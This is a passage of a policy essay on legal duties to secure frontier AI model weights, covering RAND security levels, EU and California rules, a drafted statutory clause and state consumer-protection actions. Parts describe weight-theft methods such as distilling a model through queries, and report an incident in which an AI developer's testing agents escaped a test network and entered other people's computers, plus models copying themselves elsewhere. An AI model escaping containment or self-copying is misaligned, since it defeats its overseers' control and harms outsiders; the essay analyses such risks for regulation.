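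Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, describes weights as the product of all the data, algorithms and computing that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, a thief needs only its design, which they may be able to work out from the weights file, and enough computing power. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent for about 750 words.

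Stolen model weights keep working, and their owner cannot cancel them the way a bank cancels a stolen card. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online soon after the company began sharing it with approved researchers, and Meta never regained control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of outright theft of model weights up to December 2025.

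The people at risk from a theft of model weights are mostly strangers to the developer. A leaked medical record names the patient, so the law can give that patient a notice and a right to sue. Stolen weights don't identify the people who might later be poisoned with the model's help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could distribute an unrestricted version of the model at scale.

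A developer's own losses from theft give it too little reason to spend on security. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing a model, and the theft would cost the developer $200 million in lost business. The developer's expected loss is $10 million a year, so it would not sensibly spend more than that to remove the risk. If a theft also had a 1% chance of leading to a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss to everyone else would be $50 million a year, which the developer could ignore when deciding how much to spend.

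### What California and the EU require

Almost every set of rules for frontier AI includes a duty to protect models from theft. Of the nine frameworks CSIS compared, only Anthropic's proposal to legislators lacked such a duty, which CSIS found surprising.

California's duty is weak because a large developer only has to describe its own practices accurately and follow them, even if they are poor. The developer may also redact parts of the published framework to protect its security, provided that it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. That exception is sensible, since a public list of defences would help thieves, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the practices are any good.

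The duty covers only "unreleased" weights, and that word could also cause disputes. California requires each transparency report to give the model's "release date", which for most models means the day customers can start using it. If "unreleased" is read the same way, the duty doesn't cover the weights of any model on sale, even though the developer still keeps them secret. A court would probably reject that reading, because "unreleased" describes the weights, not the service. A drafter can avoid the argument by borrowing the EU Code's phrase, "publicly available for download".

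The security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes further. It requires signatories to name the attackers they intend to keep out, taking into account what their models can do now and are likely to do soon. An appendix lists 25 security objectives, each with a suggested measure. For example, one objective is to account for every copy of the weights, and the suggested measure is a secure register of the devices that store them. Signatories may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, but they must justify the change in their report to the EU's AI Office.

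### Security levels

The field's vocabulary comes from RAND's 2024 report, which defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system can keep out.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | A measure that this level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a code |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops |
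| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection |

RAND built the levels from interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, which range from guessing passwords to a military takeover. The experts agreed much more about what weak attackers could do than about what states could. RAND said that its benchmarks were not a complete standard, so a statute that required "SL3" would give legal force to something RAND meant as guidance. The EU nearly did this when a draft of the Code set RAND's third level as the minimum, but the final text describes the attackers instead and mentions RAND's report only as an example of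 relevant guidance.

In practice, SL3 remains the usual reference point. The EU Code's minimum, which covers insiders and non-state outsiders, roughly corresponds to it. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, first applied in May 2025, is aimed at most non-state attackers but leaves out states and the most sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommended RAND's SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some other developers had made no public security commitment.

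Nobody has reached SL5, the top security level. A task force that includes security staff from the leading laboratories wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements, and Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

All five levels are technology-neutral because they describe attackers, so they would suit a hospital as well as an AI laboratory. The duty can therefore set how much security is enough, which looks like its most technical part, without mentioning AI.

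### Whose loss general security law counts

Most security laws require protection that is "reasonable" or "appropriate to the risk", but these terms mean little unless it is clear whose risk is meant.

| Law | Whose loss it guards against | Does it cover model weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret law (US and EU) | The owner's | Yes, but it imposes no duty to secure them |
| Article 32 of the EU's data protection regulation | People affected by the processing of personal data | Only if the weights contain personal data |
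| HIPAA security rule (US) | Patients | Only if the weights contain patients' data |
| Pipeline security directives (US) | People who depend on the fuel supply | No |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Users of listed services and, to some extent, society | Only if the developer belongs to a listed sector |
| Rules on dangerous germs and toxins (US) | The public | No |

Trade secret law fits model weights best but does the least to protect the public. A company can sue over a stolen secret only if it took reasonable steps to keep it secret, which gives it some reason to take precautions. But a company that takes none breaks no rule and loses only the right to sue. The law can also punish thieves, but a foreign intelligence officer who steals weights is unlikely ever to appear in court.

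Article 32 looks more promising because it sets the level of security by the risk to the "rights and freedoms of natural persons", including people who are not in the data. But it applies only to personal data. Models can memorise names and addresses from their training text, and the EU's data protection board concluded in December 2024 that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A regulator could therefore use Article 32 against a laboratory with careless security if its model is not anonymous. The duty would then depend on whether the model contains personal data, not on whether it can help make a nerve agent, so a developer could avoid the duty by removing all the personal data, even if the model remained just as dangerous.

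NIS2 comes closest to a security duty that counts harm to outsiders. Organisations in its listed sectors must take security measures proportionate to the risk, taking into account the social and economic impact of an incident. The theft of confidential data counts as an incident. A developer that also qualifies as a cloud provider may therefore already owe such a duty, though the directive was plainly written with interrupted services in mind.

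American rules on germs and toxins require a laboratory that keeps a listed organism to have a security plan, with protection graded to the risk to the public if somebody steals or releases the organism. A general duty to protect dangerous information can copy that approach, but it has to work without an official list.

### Two rules that moved in opposite directions

In May 2021 criminals used a stolen password to break into the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days. That July the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipelines as well as airports, ordered about 100 operators to take specific security steps by fixed deadlines. Operators complained that many of the steps suited office computers better than the old controllers that run pumps and valves, and sent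 the agency hundreds of requests to use other measures.

In July 2022 the TSA replaced most of the list with four outcomes. Operators had to separate their office networks from their control systems so that fuel could keep flowing if one was compromised. They also had to control access, detect intrusions, and fix known flaws in order of risk. Each operator chose its own methods, but had to write them into a plan for the agency to approve and then test whether they worked.

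American health data rules have been moving the other way. The HIPAA security rule of 2003 required hospitals, insurers and their contractors to protect electronic patient records, but labelled many of its measures "addressable". An organisation could skip an addressable measure, such as encrypting stored records, if it documented why the measure was unreasonable in its case and adopted a reasonable alternative if one existed. Many organisations treated these measures as optional.

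The flexible wording also made the rule hard to enforce. The M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas lost a laptop and two memory sticks holding unencrypted data on about 35,000 people, and the government fined it $4.3 million. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the fine because the rule required "a mechanism" for encryption, and the hospital had one, although nobody had used it on those devices.

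In January 2025 the health department proposed to make nearly every measure compulsory. Organisations would have to encrypt records, use multifactor authentication, scan for flaws every six months and hire someone to try to break into their systems every year. The department estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion, and hospital groups asked the government to withdraw the plan. There was a fair case for the proposal. In 2024 attackers entered the payment company Change Healthcare through a remote-access server without multifactor authentication and took data on about 190 million people. The 2003 rule required the company to verify users' identities but did not specify how.

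Specific rules seem to have been too rigid for pipelines and general rules too loose for health care, mainly because the two sectors are supervised differently. The TSA can read 100 plans and reject the bad ones, so it can let pipeline operators choose how to comply. Nobody approves the security plans of every American doctor's office, so under HIPAA the regulator usually learned of a bad choice only after a breach. Specific wording lets a small organisation know what to do without a regulator's help, and lets an inspector quickly check whether it has complied.

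Like pipeline operators, frontier developers are few, employ good security engineers, and use equipment that changes faster than a legislature could revise a list of required measures. The EU Code already works much like the 2022 pipeline directive, since it sets objectives and has signatories explain to a regulator why they depart from the listed measures. California offers the flexibility without the supervision, a combination that failed in health care.

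### What weights need beyond ordinary security

Of the 25 objectives in the EU Code's appendix, 23 would still make sense if "model parameters" were replaced with "the protected file", including those on strong passwords, encryption, background checks, locked data centres and testing by hired attackers. Only two depend on the file being an AI model, namely stopping the model from copying itself elsewhere and checking its training data for tampering.

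The SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, supplements a general catalogue of security controls that American government agencies use. Many of those controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. One requires an organisation to identify and authenticate certain devices before they connect, but lets it choose which ones. The SL5 draft fills that blank with the specialised chips that run AI models. A legislature could likewise write general duties into the statute, with blanks to be filled in for AI.

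Some of the blanks are hard to fill because weights are in use all day. A company can encrypt a secret formula and lock it away, but a chatbot's weights must sit decrypted in the memory of many chips while customers type. Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips do not protect weights in use well enough to meet SL5. The memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relies on a secure area in the computer's main processor, and commercial designs are not meant to withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine. The researchers warn that new security features take years to develop, so a laboratory has to press chip makers for them early.

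Thieves can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. RAND lists this among its 38 attacks, and its third security level limits how many queries one account can make. A law that forbids only the "transfer" of weights, as California's does, does not cover this method.

Weights are easier to guard than other secrets in one respect, because the file is so large. A thief can copy a one-terabyte file over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. Capping the connection at one megabit per second extends that to 93 days, which gives the security team time to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a scheme that similarly aims to slow covert theft, from minutes or hours to days or years.

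The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) argues that AI needs its own security code because of dangers such as poisoned training data and instructions hidden in the text that a model reads. These are good reasons for a general AI security code, but they matter less for a duty to prevent theft of model weights, since they mostly concern attackers who want to change how a model behaves.

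### A neutral clause

The following clause takes its threshold from California, its focus on attackers from the EU Code and its supervision from the pipeline directives:

> (1) Anyone who holds information in the course of a business must protect it against theft, copying and alteration if a thief could use it to contribute materially, beyond what public information already allows, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.
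>
> (2) The protection must be adequate against the attackers likely to want the information, including the holder's own staff and software. In deciding what is adequate, the holder must count the possible harm to others as well as its own loss.
>
> (3) The holder must send the regulator a confidential plan that names those attackers, have an independent expert test its protection every year, and tell the regulator which attackers it could not keep out.
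>
> (4) The duty ends when the holder deliberately publishes the information or securely deletes every copy.

The words "and software" in paragraph (2) cover a model that tries to copy itself, and would equally cover a hacked backup program.

The first case is a leading laboratory with a model that a foreign state wants. The SL5 draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. To resist it, the laboratory would need to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, so it could not sell access to the model over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues design SL5 mainly for models that a laboratory uses internally to automate its own research. Even for these models, their limits on moving data between sites could rule out training across several data centres.

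On the day the clause took effect, every leading laboratory would probably be in breach of paragraph (2). Adding "so far as is reasonably practicable" would solve that, but would also excuse the weakness that matters most. American nuclear law deals with the same problem by splitting responsibility between operators and the government. The regulator describes the attackers that a power plant must be able to repel, and a separate rule excuses operators from defending against enemies of the United States, which is left to the government. An AI regulator could specify each year which attackers laboratories must be able to repel, and raise the standard on a published timetable. The regulator is also better placed than a laboratory to choose those attackers. RAND's interviewees reported that most advanced state operations never become public, so a laboratory that relied on known attacks would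 underestimate the danger.

Companies cannot close all of the remaining gap themselves. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against a state that recruits or plants employees, and suggest that laboratories may need classified contracts or new legal powers. A security duty does not give a company access to intelligence files, whether its wording is general or specific to AI. Officials could at least use the report required by paragraph (3) to see where they had to help.

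The second case is a firm of twelve people. If it sells accounting software, the clause does not apply, because nobody could cause a mass killing with its files. If it runs a powerful unpublished model on its own machines under licence from a large laboratory, the clause applies. California's law would not cover the firm, because it places the duty only on large developers, not on others who hold their weights. The general wording works better here because it places the duty on whoever holds the file. The firm may be unable to afford a guarded data centre, but it can rent space from a provider that has one or use the model over the internet. A firm that can do neither should not hold the file, because it could not protect it.

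The clause would also cover some holders outside AI, such as a company with a list of unfixed flaws in power-grid equipment, which seems right. But it shares a weakness with the reporting clause. A developer that has never tested its model can argue that paragraph (1) does not apply to it.

Paragraph (4) ends the duty when a developer deliberately publishes its weights because, as RAND notes, there is no value in guarding particular copies of a model that anyone can download. The duty concerns whether the holder controls who gets the file, not whether anyone should publish it. This has the odd-looking result that a company that loses a dangerous model through carelessness breaks the law, while one that gives the same model to everybody does not. The EU Code deals with publication separately, by requiring signatories to find the risks acceptable before they make a model available.

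Publication is a better subject for AI-specific wording than security is. A neutral ban on publishing information that could help someone kill more than 50 people might close the gap, but it would also cover papers on viruses, histories of the atomic bomb and warnings about software flaws. A rule limited to AI weights would at least not restrict virologists and historians. American courts are very suspicious of bans on publication, and in the 1990s some began to treat computer source code as protected speech. How they would treat weights is unsettled.

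Published models also affect other developers' duty to protect their weights. The EU Code exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one downloadable model. It is unclear whether this covers a model that is weaker in general but better at chemistry. The neutral clause avoids the problem by basing the duty on how much the stolen file would add to a thief's ability to cause mass harm.

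### Naming the weights, or naming the laboratories

The argument from the untested model can be met with one sentence about AI:

> (5) Paragraph (1) applies to the unpublished weights of a general-purpose AI model until the holder has good evidence, from tests run without the model's safeguards, that a thief could not use the model in that way.

A student with a small model could meet this requirement by showing that stronger models are free to download. Once the statute includes the sentence setting this requirement, it needs no other mention of AI to protect weights. The regulator's detailed guidance does have to mention AI, because the regulator must decide which chips are secure enough and how many questions a customer may ask a model.

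Naming the weights in a duty does not protect the knowledge behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques that make models better, and proposes a separate set of five levels for them. RAND considers these techniques much harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a person can pass some of them on in a short conversation. Paragraph (1) covers them in principle, since "information" is not limited to files. In practice, a strict duty would mean watching employees closely and restricting where they could work next, and a legislature should hesitate before requiring that of every business.

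Some people would rather designate AI laboratories as critical infrastructure. In the United States this would achieve little by itself. American law defines critical infrastructure by the damage that would follow if it stopped working or were destroyed, and a theft of weights leaves the laboratory working normally. Designation also gives the government no general power to order better security. The TSA could issue its pipeline directives because Congress had given it authority over transport security, and no agency has equivalent authority over AI developers. The usual security standards for critical infrastructure would also be too low, since RAND cites an official American assessment that several foreign states can already penetrate such infrastructure.

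Designation would have more effect in the EU. If NIS2 listed AI developers as a sector, they would owe security duties that require them to consider harm to society, and a national authority could inspect and fine them. The duties would still need to specify which attackers developers must keep out, because NIS2 leaves that to each organisation's own risk assessment.

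## Enforcing the duties through consumer protection law

A developer that publishes a security plan makes a claim to the public, and American consumer protection law punishes companies that mislead the public. Officials can therefore enforce some safety duties without a new statute or a definition of AI. They can use laws against unfair or deceptive practices, which cover almost any trade. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law, and state attorneys general enforce their states' versions.

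### Deception and unfairness

Under a test the FTC has used since 1983, a company deceives consumers if it makes a claim or leaves something out in a way likely to mislead people acting reasonably. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

Unfairness can apply even to a company that has promised nothing. Congress wrote the test into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if:

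- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves; and
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Under the FTC's unfairness test, a small loss to each of a million people can count as a substantial injury. Customers cannot avoid a danger they cannot see, such as a badly protected database. The test also weighs the injury against the practice's benefits, which takes the cost of precautions into account, much as the negligence formula does. Because the test covers practices "likely to cause" injury, the FTC can act before anyone is hurt, but it still has to show that the people at risk are consumers.

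California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business acts, and the word "unlawful" lets the attorney general base a case on a breach of almost any other law. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the law's wording as intentionally broad, so that it covers new kinds of misconduct as well as familiar ones.

### How a published promise becomes enforceable

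In a deception case, a company makes a specific claim and then does something else. Customers who reasonably believed the claim are misled, and the claim mattered to their choice. American officials built much of privacy law through such cases in the late 1990s. No general statute required websites to protect personal data, but many sites posted privacy policies, and the FTC sued companies that broke theirs.

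Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that independent biologists will test every new model before release, and a hospital chain chooses the developer partly for that reason. The developer then falls behind schedule and releases a model that no outsider has tested. The promise is false from the day of release, and the FTC treats businesses that buy a product as consumers. Officials could sue even if nobody had used the model to make a weapon.

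A promise about reporting is harder to enforce. Suppose a company's website promises to warn any organisation within 72 hours of finding that one of its agents has entered the organisation's systems. The company finds an intrusion in March and sends the warning in May. It has broken its promise, but the organisation that needed the warning may never have read the website or bought anything from the company. Officials would have to argue that the delay misled paying customers, such as firms that let the agent work on their suppliers' networks because they expected prompt warnings.

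Suppose a developer claims that it stores its model weights only on encrypted servers and that no employee can copy them, but forty engineers keep copies on their laptops. Nobody has stolen a copy. An unfairness case would require proof that a theft was likely to injure consumers. A deception case would not, but the claim must still be material, and most people who pay for a chatbot have little reason to care where its weights are stored, because a theft would mainly endanger other people. The deception case would be stronger if the developer had made the claim to a bank or government department that asked about security before buying.

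The wording of the promise matters in all three cases. A company that says "We take safety seriously" has promised nothing that anyone can check. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, breaking a code of conduct that a trader claims to follow can count as misleading consumers, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable, not aspirational. A promise to run a named test before release would qualify.

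### Wyndham and the power to police data security

Congress never passed a general data security law, so the FTC used its authority over deceptive and unfair practices instead. The hotel company Wyndham challenged that use in court. According to the FTC, hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, took card details of more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham had allegedly stored card numbers in readable text and allowed easily guessed passwords.

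In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the general ban on unfairness could cover data security, rejecting Wyndham's argument that Congress had ruled this out by passing narrower data security laws for particular sectors. Wyndham also argued that the FTC had never told companies what security it expected. The court held that the company was entitled only to fair notice that the statute could cover its conduct, and that the cost-benefit test gave that notice, especially after hackers had broken in twice.

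Frontier developers could make the same arguments, claiming that SB 53 has replaced general law on catastrophic risk and that nobody has told them what counts as adequate testing. *Wyndham* is a good answer to the claim about SB 53, although it does not bind California's courts. It is a weaker answer to the claim about notice, because any hotel can see that it should not store card numbers in readable text, but there is no comparable consensus on how to test for a danger the field has only just noticed.

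### LabMD and orders to be reasonable

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It has to obtain an order first, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 privacy order. The FTC's power therefore comes mostly from its orders, and *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) was about how specific those orders have to be.

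An employee at LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. A federal appeals court in Atlanta assumed that LabMD's carelessness was unfair, but struck down the order.

The judges imagined what would happen if the FTC later accused LabMD of breaking the order. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme needed some extra measure, and LabMD's expert would disagree. The order would not help the judge choose between them. If the judge sided with the FTC, LabMD would face punishment for breaking a rule the order had never stated. Repeated disputes would leave the judge managing the company's security. The court contrasted this with an order that forbids a particular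 act, such as installing unauthorised programs.

*LabMD* limits the orders that officials can obtain after they find a breach, but it does not prevent a legislature from requiring reasonable care, as negligence law always has. The ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a company can challenge an FTC order in any region where it does business, so a national company can usually bring its challenge there.

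The clauses proposed in earlier sections for testing ("reasonably necessary") and security ("adequate") could therefore stand as statutory duties. Suppose, though, that a regulator finds that a developer let its models escape from a test network. An order to "use adequate containment" would merely repeat the statute. An enforceable order would be closer to this:

> Before each test of a model's hacking ability, staff from outside the test team must try to reach the internet from the test network and record the result. If they succeed, the company must not start the test until it has closed the route.

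A legislature can use general wording to postpone the technical detail, but under *LabMD* an official must supply that detail in an order before a court can punish anyone for disobeying it. Someone who understands AI testing has to write the order, and a different one for each company.

The FTC changed its drafting after the decision, announcing in January 2020 that its newer data security orders were more specific. They still required a comprehensive programme, but added measures that matched the faults in each case, such as yearly staff training, encryption, monitoring for intrusions and prompt security updates. Outside assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, and a senior manager had to certify compliance every year. Most companies accepted these orders in settlements, so courts have rarely had to decide whether the new wording is specific enough.

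### What the states did after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's July breach gave state officials a reason to try these laws on a frontier developer.

| Office | Law cited | What it sought | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa | Consumer protection and data privacy laws, none by name | Preservation of records, a halt to some hacking tests, protection for whistleblowers | The letter itself cannot compel anything |
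| Alabama | Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Answers and documents on 16 topics | Deadline passed on 14 September; no public outcome |
| California | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance | Court-ordered changes, civil penalties, surrender of profits | Suit filed on 16 November; no ruling |

In their 3 August letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the 15 attorneys general asked the company to keep 11 categories of records, including anything on earlier intrusions and on staff requests for more safeguards (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also asked it to stop evaluations that prompt models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" until it could show that it ran them responsibly. A frontier safety statute might contain a similar rule, but the attorneys general could not impose one by letter.

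Alabama followed with a subpoena, which does have legal force. The state announced that it was investigating whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products had broken consumer protection law (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) ordered OpenAI to describe every safety measure in the test that led to the breach, produce documents on any harm to any person, and hand over records of all other unauthorised intrusions by its models. It also demanded the name of everyone at OpenAI who had ever raised a concern about the safety of model testing.

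Alabama's requests fit an accident investigation better than a consumer case. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that none of them mentions Alabama's consumers. Alabama also did not ask what OpenAI had told its customers, although the company's public statements are easy to find. The state was using a consumer law to get information that an incident-reporting duty would have given it.

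California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI by early September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta already had some leverage. OpenAI signed a binding agreement in 2025 to get its corporate restructuring approved, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item relaying Politico's reporting. The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. An official can enforce an agreement like that without identifying a customer who was misled, but few developers will need a state's permission to restructure. Delaware, which also approved the restructuring, has served its own subpoena, according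 to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* closely follows the sequence of a deception case. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53.

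The investigation has already produced facts that SB 53 did not. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the state has singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

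Bonta included the public nuisance claim partly because deception law fits the breach poorly. A public nuisance is a serious interference with something the whole community shares, such as clean air or safe streets, and the state does not have to show that any consumer relied on a promise. California used the doctrine against makers of lead paint. If Bonta wins on either claim, the judge will have to decide how OpenAI must test its models, and after *LabMD* an order simply to be careful would be risky.

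### The FTC's position

The FTC has kept its ordinary deception powers over AI products. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate, but the FTC alleged in its complaint that the detector was 53 percent accurate on general content. A developer that published a false result from a biology evaluation would be making much the same kind of claim.

The FTC has become more reluctant to hold a company responsible for what customers might do with its product. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review earlier cases that might burden AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Under the theory behind that order, supplying the tool was itself unlawful because others could use it to deceive. Having dropped this theory for fake reviews,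 the FTC is unlikely to apply it to a model that could help a criminal design a weapon.

The Hugging Face breach may have changed the FTC's priorities. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports at the end of September 2026 that the FTC would probably escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. The agency appears to have filed no case since. Duball also described developers starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Donald Trump had laid out. If companies publicly commit to that framework, the FTC could enforce their commitments as it has enforced voluntary promises about transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

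### Injury to people who are not customers

Lawyers interviewed in August by MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, disagreed about whether any of this covers a laboratory's internal tests. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology suggested a false-advertising case that would compare OpenAI's blog posts about safety with its actual practices, since the company markets itself partly on safety. Alan Raul, president of the Future of Privacy Forum, called it a "stretch" to apply consumer law to a non-commercial test that did not directly affect consumers. Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face had told a panel that the agents read no user records.

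Dong's theory is stronger than Raul allows, because a false claim about testing can mislead customers even if the test doesn't affect them. Raul's objection is much stronger against an unfairness claim, which requires a substantial injury to consumers. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, pointed out that many state laws are most flexible when an attorney general uses them, and that Alabama's includes a catch-all for any "unconscionable, false, misleading, or deceptive" practice. A court may still ask for some connection to Alabama's consumers.

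These laws also don't help a company plan. They don't require it to run an evaluation, warn a victim or secure a file until a regulator gets an order or the company makes a promise. The subpoenas came more than a month after the breach, and the lawsuit four months after it. Wilf-Townsend would prefer transparency before a serious incident, and warned against treating flexible laws as a reason not to write specific ones.

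The threat of penalties can still make companies careful in advance. California can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law, and a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A developer's safety page may have millions of readers, so the penalties for a misleading one could be large, but the easiest way for the developer to reduce that risk is to take the page down.

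### Making companies publish

Suppose one developer promises outside testing and skips it once, while its competitor never promises or does any. Deception law can punish only the first. Its lawyers will probably advise it to replace "we will" with "we may", which would leave officials with no firm promise to enforce.

SB 53 prevents large developers from staying silent by requiring them to publish their frameworks, follow them, and explain any material change within 30 days. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. That ban does not depend on a consumer, so it would cover the example of the forty laptops even if no customer cared about them.

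A developer can still promise very little, such as to use outside assessors "where appropriate". It can also weaken a published commitment if it gives a reason.

California has made companies publish their policies before, in a law that does not mention AI. Since 2004, its Online Privacy Protection Act has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. Privacy policies soon became almost universal, which gave officials commitments to enforce. But many companies wrote policies that reserved the right to do nearly anything with the data. Frontier AI frameworks have more expert readers, so a vague one may embarrass the company that wrote it, but that pressure is a weak substitute for a minimum standard.

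A drafter can reduce the problem with general wording that attaches to the testing, reporting and security duties:

> (1) A business with duties under this Act must publish how it carries them out. For each duty it must name at least one step it will always take, in terms that an outsider could check.
>
> (2) The business breaks this Act if it fails to take a published step, or misleads anyone about it, whether or not that person is a consumer and whether or not anyone suffers harm.
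>
> (3) It may withdraw a published step only for products it has not yet begun to develop, and must first give the public 30 days' notice and its reasons.

Paragraph (3) extends a principle from privacy law to AI. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, the seller of Hooked on Phonics, for changing its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had collected under the old one. The paragraph would stop a developer from dropping a promised biology test when a nearly finished model looked likely to fail it. It would also need an exception, which a regulator could approve, for promised steps that turn out to be useless or unsafe.

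The clause doesn't mention AI. It covers businesses that say nothing, are vague or back out at the last minute. A business could still promise a trivial step and keep that promise, and only the underlying duty to test can make that unlawful.

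## Dividing each duty between statute, regulator and technical standard

The general clauses on testing, reporting and security all contain terms that somebody has to make specific, such as "reasonably necessary" and "adequate". Legislatures usually deal with this by putting a general duty in the statute and leaving the AI-specific detail to rules, codes or standards, which are easier to change. A drafter who does this has to decide who writes the detail, how much they may decide and which official applies it. In the United States, the drafter also has to consider whether Congress might later strike out the detail and leave only the general duty.

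### From the AI Act to a test plan

The EU's duty to evaluate the most capable models runs through four levels.

| Level | What it adds | Who writes it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing | Parliament and the Council | New legislation |
| Code of Practice | A list of methods, safety margins and outside evaluators | Independent experts, with nearly 1,000 participants | Revision led by the Commission's AI Office |
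| Harmonised standard, once one exists | Detailed technical procedures | Private European standards bodies | Revision by those bodies |
| Developer's framework | When to test, and which results call for which safeguards | The developer | Review at least once a year |

Article 55 does not name any evaluation method, but the Code of Practice lists several, including benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories must also run shorter tests at set points during development, and leave a margin in case their testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. Each developer chooses those points, so one might test after every month of training and another each time it doubles the compute. Signatories must send the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business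 days of confirming it.

Under Article 55, a developer can rely on the Code only until a European harmonised standard covers the duty. A developer that met the standard would then be legally presumed to comply. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing such standards for high-risk AI systems. For the most capable models, developers can still rely on the Code.

The levels change at different speeds. The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, and they took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Eight months is quick for EU legislation, but the amendments largely postponed duties, and adding new ones would probably take longer. The Commission can change the compute threshold with only a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Act names more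 efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to change the threshold.

California has almost nothing between the statute and the developer's framework. The legislature set the definitions, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to them, and each developer writes its own detail. Singer and colleagues defend this division of work, in which companies design the safety practices and officials verify them. They also list questions the state still has to settle, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. A regulator with rulemaking power could answer both, but California's officials can mostly only publish advice or ask the legislature to act.

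### What rulemaking power adds

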